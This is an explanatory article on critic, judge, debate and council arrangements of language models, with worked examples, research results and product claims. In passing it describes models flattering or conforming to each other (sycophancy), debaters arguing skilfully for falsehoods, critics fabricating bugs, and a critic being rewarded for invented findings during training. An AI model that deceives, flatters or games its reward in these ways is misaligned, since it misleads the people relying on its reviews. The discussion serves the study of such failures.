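# Critic and judge models in multi-model workflows

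## What critic and judge models do in a workflow

A large language model is a program, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that writes text in response to a prompt. A multi-model workflow splits a task across several calls to such models. One call produces a design, plan, program or answer, other calls check it for faults, and sometimes a further call settles any remaining disputes. The calls may go to models from different developers, or to one model under different instructions. Researchers proposed an early form of this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Since 2023, a separate line of research has used it to get more accurate answers, and in 2025 and 2026 it reached consumer and office software under names such as "council" and "critique".

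### One run, step by step

Suppose a team asks for the architecture of an online shop's order service. The *author model* drafts it: a web server writes each order to a database and puts a message on a queue, and a worker process reads the queue and charges the customer's card. The workflow sends this draft, with the team's requirements, to a *critic*, a model whose prompt asks for faults. The critic returns three:

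- If the worker crashes after charging a card but before marking the message as done, the queue delivers the message again and the customer pays twice.
- The database runs on one machine with a nightly backup, so a disk failure could lose a day's orders.
- The server writes card numbers to its logs.

Each of these is a *finding*, a single fault that a critic reports. The author model accepts the finding about the double charge and revises the design so that every order carries a unique key, which the payment provider checks before charging. It disputes the rest. It replies to the finding about the database that the requirements allow short outages, and to the one about card numbers that the customer's browser sends them straight to the payment provider, so they never reach the server's logs.

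A *judge* (some systems call it an arbiter) now receives the requirements, the draft, the two disputed findings and the rebuttals. It dismisses the finding about the logs but upholds the one about the database, because the requirements allow a short outage but nothing in them permits losing paid orders. The author model then adds a standby copy of the database. One cycle of criticism and reply is called a *round*. The workflow can stop here or send the revised draft back to the critic.

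Some workflows put a *second critic* between the critic and the author model to check whether the findings are real and the list is complete. In this run, it could have removed the log finding before the author model replied to it. It might also have flagged that the design doesn't cover a declined card.

Any of these steps can go wrong. The author model could have accepted the log finding and added a useless component to address it, and the judge could have chosen whichever text was more confidently worded.

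### Four arrangements

The arrangements in common use differ mainly in what each model gets to read.

In a loop between a critic and an author model, the critic receives the task and the current draft, and the author model receives its own draft and the critic's findings. No one else settles disagreements between them. If the workflow runs for a fixed number of rounds, the author model makes the final decision, but if it runs until the critic reports no more findings, the critic does.

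When critics work in parallel with a judge, each receives the same draft, perhaps with separate instructions to look at security or cost, and none sees what the others found. The judge reads all the lists, merges duplicates, throws out findings it considers false and passes on the rest. If two critics report the same fault, neither has copied the other, so their agreement is some evidence that the fault is real. It is weaker evidence if both critics are copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

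In *debate*, models read each other's answers or arguments and respond over one or more rounds. Without a judge, each model writes its own answer, then repeatedly reads the others and revises until the group agrees or the rounds run out. When there is a judge, the debaters usually take opposite sides and the judge reads the transcript. After the opening round, the answers are no longer independent, so a model can pick up either a correction or a mistake from another model.

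In a council, members answer separately, then each reads and ranks all the answers. A chair uses the answers and rankings to write the final answer. Members do not revise their answers after reading the others, so the original answers stay independent. The final answer depends heavily on the chair, which can discard a correct answer that only one member gave.

Duke University's *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning, Verification and Decision Making* (2026) defines a "council" more loosely, as a structured prompt or workflow that asks for several perspectives on one question, with parts such as a skeptic, a citation checker and a final synthesizer. A single model can play all of these parts in one reply, but it then generates each part with the earlier ones in its context, so the perspectives aren't independent. According to the guide, no prompt can force a model to give a true answer,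 and a council at best improves the process around an answer.

### Two origins of debate

Developers train models partly on human judgments of their output, but a person cannot soundly judge an answer whose flaws are too subtle to see. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game to address this problem. Two agents receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and names a winner.

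Irving and colleagues give an example in which two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known none of this beforehand. Each agent has a reason to raise whatever damages the other's case. The proposal depends on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than lying successfully, which Irving and colleagues present as something to test in each setting.

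"AI safety via debate" supports the use of debate with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Suppose a judge can run only for polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent can give it a proof to check, it can answer those in NP. If two agents argue in turn for a polynomial number of moves, and both play perfectly, it can answer those in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

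For example, suppose Alice claims a total for the primes up to some very large number and gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime. For a range up to 2ⁿ, this takes about *n* halvings, while a direct count would have to cover 2ⁿ numbers.

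That result depends heavily on perfect play. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) pointed out that the original scheme required the honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and worked only for systems without randomness. The paper introduced protocols that also cover systems with random behaviour, and in which the honest side needs a polynomial number of steps even when the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Experiments on whether debate helps real judges have given mixed results, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts.

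The 2018 proposal was also more a training method than a workflow. The agents learn from winning and losing debates, and after training, an agent can answer without a debate.

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) aimed to make a group of models answer correctly more often. Several copies of a ChatGPT model answered the same question. Each copy then received the others' answers with an instruction to update its own, and this step was repeated. Most tests used three copies and two rounds of debate. The debates had no judge or assigned sides, and the copies almost always settled on one answer.

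Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, kept the opposing sides and the judge. They wanted to address a failure they named degeneration of thought, in which a model that has become confident in an answer produces no new ideas when asked to reflect, even if the answer is wrong. They prompted one debater to argue an affirmative side and the other to disagree, with each reading the whole exchange so far. After every round, the judge decided whether a correct solution had emerged. If the rounds ran out first, the judge extracted an answer from the transcript. Both they and Du and colleagues reported higher accuracy than the same models reached alone.

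Success at one of these aims is weak evidence of success at the other. A debate helps with supervision if a weaker judge reaches better verdicts with it than without it, including when one debater argues skilfully for something false. It helps with accuracy if the final answer is better than the same models would have produced with less compute. For example, a debate between two debaters who have read a story might raise the score of a judge who hasn't read it from 50% to 75% on questions about the story. That helps with supervision, but if either debater would have scored 90% when simply asked, anyone who only wanted the answers would have done better to ask that debater. Conversely, three cooperative copies of a model may correct each other's arithmetic very well, but this doesn't show whether a judge would catch a debater trained to win with a bad argument.

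### Products, and the evidence their makers offer

The best-known council is LLM Council, a small web app that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, published as a hobby project in November 2025. The app sends a question to several models, asks them to review and rank each other's work, and has a "Chairman" model write the final response, according to his description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*. He makes no claim about accuracy in that description. VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy quietly sketches the missing...* reports that he built the app because he wanted company while reading a book, wrote it largely with AI assistants, and announced that he would not support it.

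Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council in February 2026. Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models* describes how a user picks three models, each answers independently, and a synthesiser model tabulates where they agree, where they differ and what only one of them noticed. CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* adds that the synthesiser resolves conflicts where it can and writes a single answer. Neither account describes the members reading or ranking each other's answers, so this is closer to separate answers with a judge than to Karpathy's design. Perplexity's announcement, reproduced in LeBigData's *Perplexity lance Model Council* (2026), promised a "more accurate, higher-confidence answer". Neither Mint nor CIOL reports a test of that claim, and LeBigData warns that agreement among several models can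 make the result look more reliable than it is.

In March 2026, Microsoft added two features to Researcher, the agent in its Copilot assistant that compiles long reports from the web and a user's work files. Council runs an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model side by side. According to Microsoft's support page, it keeps both full reports and adds a summary of their agreements and differences. In Critique, GPT drafts a report and Claude reviews it, according to Microsoft's instructions for that feature. Claude checks the reliability of sources, completeness and whether each key claim has a citation, then produces the improved report itself, with no step in which GPT can contest the findings.

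*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog (gauravanand, 2026), reports Critique's results on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten domains that researchers from Perplexity and academia had released the month before. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the reports against a rubric for each task, with five runs per question. Researcher with Critique scored 57.4, and the other systems in Microsoft's chart scored between 25.3 and 50.4. The seven-point gap to the next-best system is a difference between whole products, which differ in many ways besides the use of a critic.

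The comparison with Researcher running on a single model is more informative. Reviewed reports scored 3.33 higher for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 higher for presentation and 2.58 higher for factual accuracy, and the improvement was statistically significant in eight of the ten domains. But the reviewed reports also had an extra pass of work, and gauravanand reports no run in which GPT reviewed its own draft, so the gain could come from a second look by any model. The post gives no figures for Council.

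An agent in a coding tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code can start a *subagent*, a separate model call with its own instructions and context, and ask it to review a code change. The subagent reads what the main agent passes along and any files it opens, then returns only its report. The two form a loop between author and critic in which the critic has not seen the reasoning that led to the code.

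### Sycophancy

All of these arrangements depend on models disagreeing when they have grounds to, but language models are known to tend towards *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with or flattering someone at the expense of accuracy. Researchers suspect that it comes partly from training on human approval. In the usual procedure, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to score well on that prediction. If people even slightly prefer answers that share their opinions, the training rewards agreement.

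A model may also adopt another model's answer only because the other model gave it. This is *conformity between models*, and it may have a different cause. Du and colleagues noticed early that the model copies in their debates were rather "agreeable". They guessed that training on instructions or human feedback was responsible, but did not test this. They did find that prompts that made the copies less likely to change their solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

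### What a workflow has to beat

A workflow that calls a model nine times should do better than a single answer, so showing that it does is not much of an achievement. *Self-refinement*, in which one model criticises and revises its own work, is harder to beat. So is a *majority vote*, which takes the most common of several independent answers.

These comparisons are fair only at *matched compute*, when each method gets the same number of model calls or tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text). Suppose three models debate a question by each answering it and then revising twice, which makes nine calls. Suppose also that the question has two possible answers and that a model is right 70% of the time, with errors that are independent from one call to the next. A majority vote of three such answers is right about 78% of the time, and a majority vote of nine about 90%. A debate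 that reached 85% would beat the vote of three but lose to the vote of nine, which uses the same number of calls. Actual votes gain less than this because a model repeats its mistakes, so its errors are not independent. But counting calls understates the compute a debate uses, because its later calls must also read everyone's earlier answers.

Voting works only when a program can count matching answers, and two service architectures will never be identical. Liang and colleagues had the same problem with translations, so for their comparison they drew four from the model and used a separate quality-scoring program to pick the best. Similarly, a workflow could draft several designs and have a judge choose one, but the outcome would depend on the judge as much as on the drafts.

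## What a critic model catches and what it invents

A critic can find only the faults that its input lets it detect. It needs the original request as well as the work under review, because many faults, such as the nightly backup in the order service, depart from the request but aren't errors in themselves. The workflow may also provide supporting material, such as the rest of a codebase, and tools for searching files or running tests. Without tools, the critic has to predict what a program would do instead of running it.

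The prompt usually also sets the form of the reply. A typical finding gives the fault's location, a description and a severity, and some workflows also ask for a verdict on the whole work. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) used such a prompt to test how well models review code. Each model was to report only problems it could trace to a specific line, and not to invent behaviour that the code did not show. It also had to label each problem P0 (a production bug), P1 (something to fix before accepting the change) or P2 (a credible risk). The location makes a finding easier to check, since the author model or a second critic can go to the line and see whether the claim holds.

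### Why real and false findings rise together

A critic rarely has proof that something is wrong, and its instructions influence how much evidence it needs before it reports a fault. Telling it to find every fault reduces the evidence it needs, so it reports real faults it would otherwise have left out, but also sound choices that merely look unusual. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found this in code review agents built on two frontier models. An agent designed to find all hidden issues could produce few useful findings compared with spurious ones.

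A critic's *precision* is the share of its findings that are real faults, and its *recall* is the share of the real faults that it finds. Suppose a design has 40 checkable points, of which 4 are faulty and 36 are sound. A critic that catches 75% of the faulty points and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones returns 3 real findings and, on average, 3.6 false ones. Its precision is only about 45%, even though it judged 90% of the sound points correctly.

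Now add a second critic that keeps 90% of the real findings and removes 70% of the false ones.

| | Real findings | False findings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First critic alone | 3 | 3.6 | 45% | 75% |
| With the second critic | 2.7 | 1.08 | 71% | 67.5% |

The second critic can only remove findings here, so it can't raise recall. It also improves precision less if the two critics share misconceptions, because it will approve the false findings that result from them.

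Precision also depends on how many faults the design contains. If only one of the 40 points is faulty, the first critic returns 0.75 real findings and 3.9 false ones on average, a precision of 16%. So the same critic has lower precision when a better author model writes the design. Its precision also falls in the second round of a loop, because the author model has fixed most of the real faults and the critic has already missed the remaining ones once.

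False findings matter in workflows that run until the critic reports nothing. If they occur independently, the first critic would return an empty list for a faultless 40-point design only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰). With the second critic filtering, this rises to about 30%. Such a workflow needs a limit on rounds or a rule for ignoring minor findings.

### Two early critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries, with or without eight critiques from their best model. Some summaries came from the same model and some from people writing honestly. Others came from people who had deliberately planted a subtle flaw, so the researchers knew of a flaw that could be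 found.

People found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques (each within about 5 points). The people who had planted the flaws accepted as valid 73% of the critiques written without help and 71% of those written with it, so recall rose with almost no loss of precision. The assisted results measure the person and the model together, because people chose which of the model's suggestions to use. When Saunders and colleagues compared model and human critiques directly, the model's were still substantially less helpful.

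They also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could point out the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities shrank in larger models, which suggests that the models had relevant knowledge that their critiques left out. Larger models could also use critiques to improve their own summaries, but the improvement did not clearly justify the compute it used. Generating several direct revisions and picking the best appeared to work better.

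*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Given a question and an answer, it quoted parts of the answer and commented on each. To get difficult examples with known faults, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the critic to write critiques that would score well.

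CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' Python experience, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely beat the models, but they consider the group representative of the contractors they employ. On code with naturally occurring ChatGPT errors, contractors preferred the model's critique to the human one 63% of the time.

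The models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less often than an ordinary ChatGPT model, but McAleese and colleagues still called the rate "quite high". The models that invented more bugs were also more likely to catch real ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest score, which added a bonus for each passage the critique commented on to its predicted quality. A larger bonus produced longer critiques that missed fewer bugs but invented more.

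When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they commonly deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and much more comprehensive than those of people working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques but more than the unaided human ones. The contractors did the job of the second critic in the worked example, and their editing gave a better tradeoff between comprehensiveness and invented bugs than any setting of the length bonus.

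McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. Part of the difference could come from the critic picking out weaker answers, and part from confident objections persuading reviewers to mark answers down without good reason.

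### Model reviews against known faults

Most recent tests use *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code that other developers review before merging. SWE-PRBench has 350 of these, with the comments human reviewers wrote at the time. Kumar tested eight models on 100 of them, and GPT-5.2 sorted every model comment into one of three classes. A comment was "confirmed" if it matched a human comment, "plausible" if it was correct but no human had raised it, and "fabricated" if it was factually wrong or referred to code the model had not seen.

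With only the changed lines and a short summary to read, the models found between 21% and 31% of the issues that people had raised. They fabricated between 19% and 42% of their comments, averaged over three amounts of context. DeepSeek V3 found the most issues, 31%, and fabricated about the same percentage of its comments. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B both found about 22% of the issues, but GPT-4o fabricated 19% of its comments and Llama 42%. Giving one critic a more demanding instruction raises both its recall and its false findings, but a model that fabricates more than another does not necessarily find more issues.

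These detection rates measure how often a model raises the same issues as human reviewers, not the share of bugs it would catch. Reviewers also comment on design and maintainability, and a model gets no credit for reporting a serious bug that they missed. Kumar did not measure how many of the same issues a second human reviewer would find, but took an estimate of 50–70% from earlier literature. The scoring is also approximate, as a blind check of 30 comments against the scoring rules agreed with the judge model 83% of the time. Most of the models tested were already old or small when the test came out.

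*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) also uses issues that human reviewers raised, and the automated review tools it covers found about 40%. Two other tests use actual bugs, so tools don't have to match human taste, but their results differ widely. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) takes 584 defects from reported software issues and traces each to the pull request it came from. The strongest agents detected about a third, and Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, detected 8.1%.

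*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests agents on 1,800 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and two large industrial ones. On the open-source code, the best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5, included in its first five comments 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards. The second figure is more impressive because those bugs had got past whatever checks the change received at the time. Scores were up to 25.5% lower on the industrial code, and agents also did worse on large and varied changes.

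The gap between one third and four fifths makes SWE-PRBench's maximum of 31% a poor guide to what the best current critics catch. It doesn't measure progress, because the tests differ in their bugs, agents and scoring. False findings are harder to judge from these numbers. If a change contains one known bug and the critic makes five comments, a test that checks only for the known bug gives the same score whether the other four are useful or invented. *CR-Bench-v2* therefore also measures the share of comments that a developer could act on.

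Additional context can make a critic model worse or better. All eight of Kumar's models scored worse when he added the surrounding code and outlines of the tests, though the prompt grew only from about 2,000 tokens to 2,500. He thinks the models had trouble keeping their attention on the changed lines. But his models received a fixed bundle of text and couldn't look anything up. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it access to the whole codebase and let it run code. Telling a critic to be stricter only trades between missed issues and false alarms, while evidence from running the code can reduce both.

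Critics may not use the tools they have. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, agents spent most of their turns reading and searching, and even Claude Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns. Some agents also accepted misleading descriptions that came with the change under review. A workflow can reduce that risk by giving the critic the original request but not the author model's account of how well it met that request.

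### How OpenAI and Anthropic count useful findings

OpenAI's code reviewer, part of its Codex coding tool, deliberately gives up some recall for precision. Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to report findings that maximise this quantity:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

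In the worked example, suppose each real finding saves an hour, checking any finding takes ten minutes, and a false one wastes another twenty. The first critic's unfiltered list then saves about 42 minutes overall, and the second critic's filtered list saves about 103. But if each real finding saves ten hours, the unfiltered list saves about 28 hours and the filtered one about 26. A filter that drops one real finding in ten is therefore worth using for ordinary bugs, but not for a fault that could lose customers' orders.

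OpenAI has measured the usefulness of review comments in several ways. For *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced engineers rated comments on recent open-source changes for correctness and importance. OpenAI reports that its specially trained GPT-5-Codex made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. Trębacz and colleagues report that code authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the deployed reviewer's comments, and that over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

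Each of these counts measures something slightly different from precision. An author may change the code to satisfy a false finding, especially when an AI assistant makes the edit, or leave a real but minor fault alone. Reactions come only from people who chose to react. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) is stricter about suggested edits and counts one as adopted only if a later commit in the same pull request changes the exact line. This excludes fixes made elsewhere in the code but still includes unrelated edits to that line.

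Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) described a reviewer in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, then verify the findings to remove false ones and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15–25. In Anthropic's own use, 84% of changes over 1,000 lines received findings, with an average of 7.5 issues. For changes under 50 lines, the figures were 31% and 0.5.

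Anthropic also states that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, but it doesn't explain how the marking worked. If a finding counts as correct unless someone objects, the figure leaves out every false finding that an engineer ignored or never checked. OpenAI's 52.7% has the opposite bias, since it counts every comment that led to no change as a failure. The two numbers therefore can't show which reviewer is more precise. They don't measure recall either, because nobody knows how many faults the reviewed code contained.

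### Training a critic without paying for invented faults

The simplest way to train a critic is to reward it for every fault it reports, but this teaches it to report as many as possible. To reward only real faults, someone must check each one, and a person may not be able to check an obscure claim about unfamiliar code. CriticGPT's training partly solved this problem by having contractors insert bugs into code. A contractor who has just inserted a bug can easily see whether a critique mentions it, but still has to judge the critique's other claims.

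Another approach is to compare the critic's overall verdict with an expert's. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began this way in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, when they trained a model to check mathematical proofs. The critic read a problem and a proof, listed any issues, and scored the proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors, or 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians had scored the same proofs, and the critic's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs, provided its reply had the required format.

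This reward does not depend on the list of issues. Suppose experts scored a proof 0 because its seventh step ignores a case. If the critic invents an error in the second step, misses the one in the seventh and also gives a 0, it receives the full reward of 1, as if it had found the real error. Training would then reinforce the invented finding along with the correct score.

Shao and colleagues closed this gap with a further checker, called a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the critic's analysis, then judges whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the critic's score. The team trained it on mathematicians' quality ratings of a set of the critic's analyses. They then multiplied the critic's original reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an analysis rated 0 earned no reward even when its score for the proof was right.

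On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed just as accurate. However, the same checker produced both quality figures, and the critic had been trained to score well on it, so some of the gain may come from learning what the checker accepts. The idea is still sound, because confirming that a reported error exists is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues observed this in practice and later used majority votes among such checks to label new proofs without human graders.

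A critic that works well in training may be a bad one for people to use. According to Trębacz and colleagues, over-sensitivity is acceptable in an automatic check that scores code during training, and the check can use extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer has to infer what the developer wanted and keep the developer's trust, so the team trains the two separately.

### When the author model is its own critic

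*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested self-refinement on questions with known answers. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with that review in its prompt. It had no tools or outside information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets of 1,319 and 1,221 questions, and the other models answered 200 from each.

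| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. This is more likely for a strong model because it has few mistakes to fix and many right answers to spoil. GPT-4's first answers on the 200 mathematics problems included 9 mistakes. If a self-review fixed 6 of these but also talked the model out of 5% of its 191 right answers, it would spoil about 10.

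Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to using the correct answers to decide when to stop, so that a model revised only when it was wrong. This raised GPT-3.5's score on the everyday-knowledge questions from 75.8% to 89.7%, but the correct answers aren't available in a real task.

In one writing task, self-correction appeared to raise the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt contained requirements that the first prompt had left out. With the full requirements in the first prompt, a single answer scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1. In a workflow, a critic that receives a checklist the author model never saw may likewise get credit for an improvement that a better first prompt would have achieved.

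Newer models still have this problem. Qiu and Gill (2026) found in *Adversarial Review* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% of 105 programming tasks with or without self-refinement. Shao and colleagues saw a similar weakness in their proof-writing model before they trained it to check itself. When they asked it to write and assess a proof in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic could easily find flaws.

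A separate call to the same model may do better, particularly with tools. OpenAI's Codex uses one underlying model to write code and to review it. Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on those written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on its own model's code. But the comparison covers only the faults that the reviewer reported, so it would not reveal faults that both the writer and the reviewer tend to miss. In a separate test on known issues, the researchers found that cutting the reviewer's thinking budget reduced its recall more on Codex's code than on human code.

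Training can change how a model critiques more than prompting does. Shao and colleagues trained the proof writer to append an assessment of its proof, and based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the assessment. The writer received the assessment reward only if the assessment matched the critic's score and described real issues. It therefore got more reward for admitting an error than for hiding it, and more still for fixing the error before replying. On 31 difficult olympiad problems, its proofs improved over up to eight attempts guided by its own assessments, although DeepSeek's own critic scored them.

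For the hardest problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and used the findings to write better versions for up to 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. A single model did all the writing and checking, without an answer key. So self-correction without outside feedback is possible, at least for proofs and with a great deal of compute. On the problems it did not fully solve, the model typically found the faults in its proofs but could not fix them.

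## What happens to a design when critics challenge it

A correct finding improves a design only if the author model revises the draft. For each finding, the author model can make a local change, reject the finding with a reason, or discard the affected part and design it again. Its instructions strongly influence which it does. An instruction to address every comment prevents it from rejecting false ones, and an instruction to keep changes small makes it less likely to redesign a part.

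In the order service, for example, the author model could answer the objection to the nightly backup by backing up every hour. This small change would still leave up to an hour of paid orders at risk. If the author model redesigned the storage from scratch, it might add a standby copy of the database, but it might also leave out the unique key it had added earlier to prevent double charges.

### Revising can break what already worked

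Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured this kind of damage with IFEval, a benchmark of writing instructions whose requirements a program can check, so the measurement did not rely on a model's opinion. A model's 1,080 responses initially met about 84% of 1,664 requirements. The researchers had the model revise its responses under several kinds of feedback, then ran the program again.

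When the model was told to revise but given no findings, it fixed 98 requirements it had missed and broke 56 it had met. When it was given findings from a critic that received the responses but not the instructions, it fixed 90 and broke 331, and the share of requirements met fell to 70%. The critic had wrongly reported 185 of the broken requirements as faults. The model broke the other 146, which the critic had not mentioned, while editing something else. A workflow should therefore check the whole revised draft against the original requirements, including the parts that no critic flagged.

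A critic that could read the instructions did much better, raising the share of requirements met by 3.8 percentage points. A perfect list of the failed requirements, supplied by the checking program, raised it by 5.9 points. But the bare instruction to revise raised it by 2.5 points, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that the critic beat that instruction. So about two thirds of this critic's apparent benefit came from having the author model revise with the requirements available. A test of a critic needs to include the bare instruction as a comparison.

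But another pass can do harm. On school mathematics problems, the same bare instruction led the model to spoil 69 of 265 correct solutions, similar to what Huang and colleagues found with self-refinement. One precaution is to act on fewer findings. When the model responded only to the most severe complaint from the critic that lacked the instructions, the damage fell by about 60%, but the responses were still worse than the originals.

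### Twelve ways to review a software design

Few experiments compare many review arrangements on the same design tasks. In *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement*, Kanamarlapudi and K (2026) tried 12 arrangements on eight tasks, from a URL shortener to an order-processing system. They ran each arrangement five times per task, which would make 480 runs, but they report 520.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the designs. In the cross-family arrangement, the critic was OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. GPT-OSS, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored every final design from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities, such as error handling, testability and simplicity. The combined score counts each Claude model's score twice and GPT-OSS's once.

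| Arrangement | Combined score | GPT-OSS | Opus | Sonnet | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic demanding rewrites | 4.637 | 4.415 | 4.553 | 4.834 | $0.43 |
| Cross-family critic | 4.606 | 4.473 | 4.406 | 4.872 | $0.27 |
| Three models taking turns as author | 4.596 | 4.466 | 4.459 | 4.799 | $0.54 |
| Three specialist critics | 4.552 | 4.441 | 4.408 | 4.753 | $0.18 |
| Single draft | 4.514 | 4.342 | 4.361 | 4.754 | $0.08 |
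| Self-refinement | 4.503 | 4.353 | 4.339 | 4.742 | $0.33 |
| Same-model critic | 4.493 | 4.370 | 4.286 | 4.763 | $0.42 |
| Accept-or-reject critic | 4.431 | 4.345 | 4.263 | 4.642 | $0.20 |
| Debate with a judge | 4.353 | 4.391 | 4.195 | 4.493 | $0.15 |
| Merge guided by a rubric | 4.326 | 4.299 | 4.160 | 4.507 | $0.34 |
| Plain merge | 3.752 | 3.944 | 3.443 | 3.965 | $0.34 |
| "Dialectical" merge | 3.655 | 3.734 | 3.595 | 3.675 | $0.33 |

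Only four arrangements beat the single draft. Self-refinement and a same-model critic cost four to five times as much as the draft and scored slightly lower. Kanamarlapudi and K recommend debate to readers who want the best quality per dollar, but in their table a single draft costs about half as much as debate and scores 0.16 higher.

The largest gains were small. The critic that demanded rewrites added 0.123 to the single draft's score and the cross-family critic added 0.092, or about 1.5 and 1.1 points out of a maximum of 60 across 12 qualities. With the merged designs excluded, the choice of arrangement explained only 14.5% of the variation in scores. The rest came from differences between tasks, differences between runs of the same arrangement, and other causes.

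The cross-family critic nevertheless outperforms the same-model critic fairly consistently, with a *p*-value of 0.0001 in a paired test. The paper's table of paired tests does not compare either of the two leading arrangements with the single draft, although someone deciding whether to pay for a critic would want that comparison.

GPT-OSS was both the cross-family critic and one of the evaluators, so it could have favoured designs that followed its own advice. The scores show no sign of this. GPT-OSS scored the cross-family designs 0.103 higher than the same-model ones, a smaller margin than Opus (0.120) or Sonnet (0.109) gave, and neither Claude model had taken part in the designs.

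The reason this critic helped is less clear. Kanamarlapudi and K favour the explanation that a critic from a different model family may detect different faults. But they tested only one pairing, and GPT-OSS might simply be better than Gemini at reviewing designs. To separate the two explanations, they would also have needed to have each model review designs that GPT-OSS wrote.

In the paper's table, only Opus ranked the rewrite arrangement first, although the paper also states that all three evaluators did. Sonnet placed it second, behind the cross-family critic, and GPT-OSS fourth. Opus's score accounts for more than 60% of the arrangement's gain over the single draft, partly because the combined score counts it twice. With equal weights, the rewrite arrangement still comes first, but its lead over the cross-family critic shrinks from 0.031 to 0.017.

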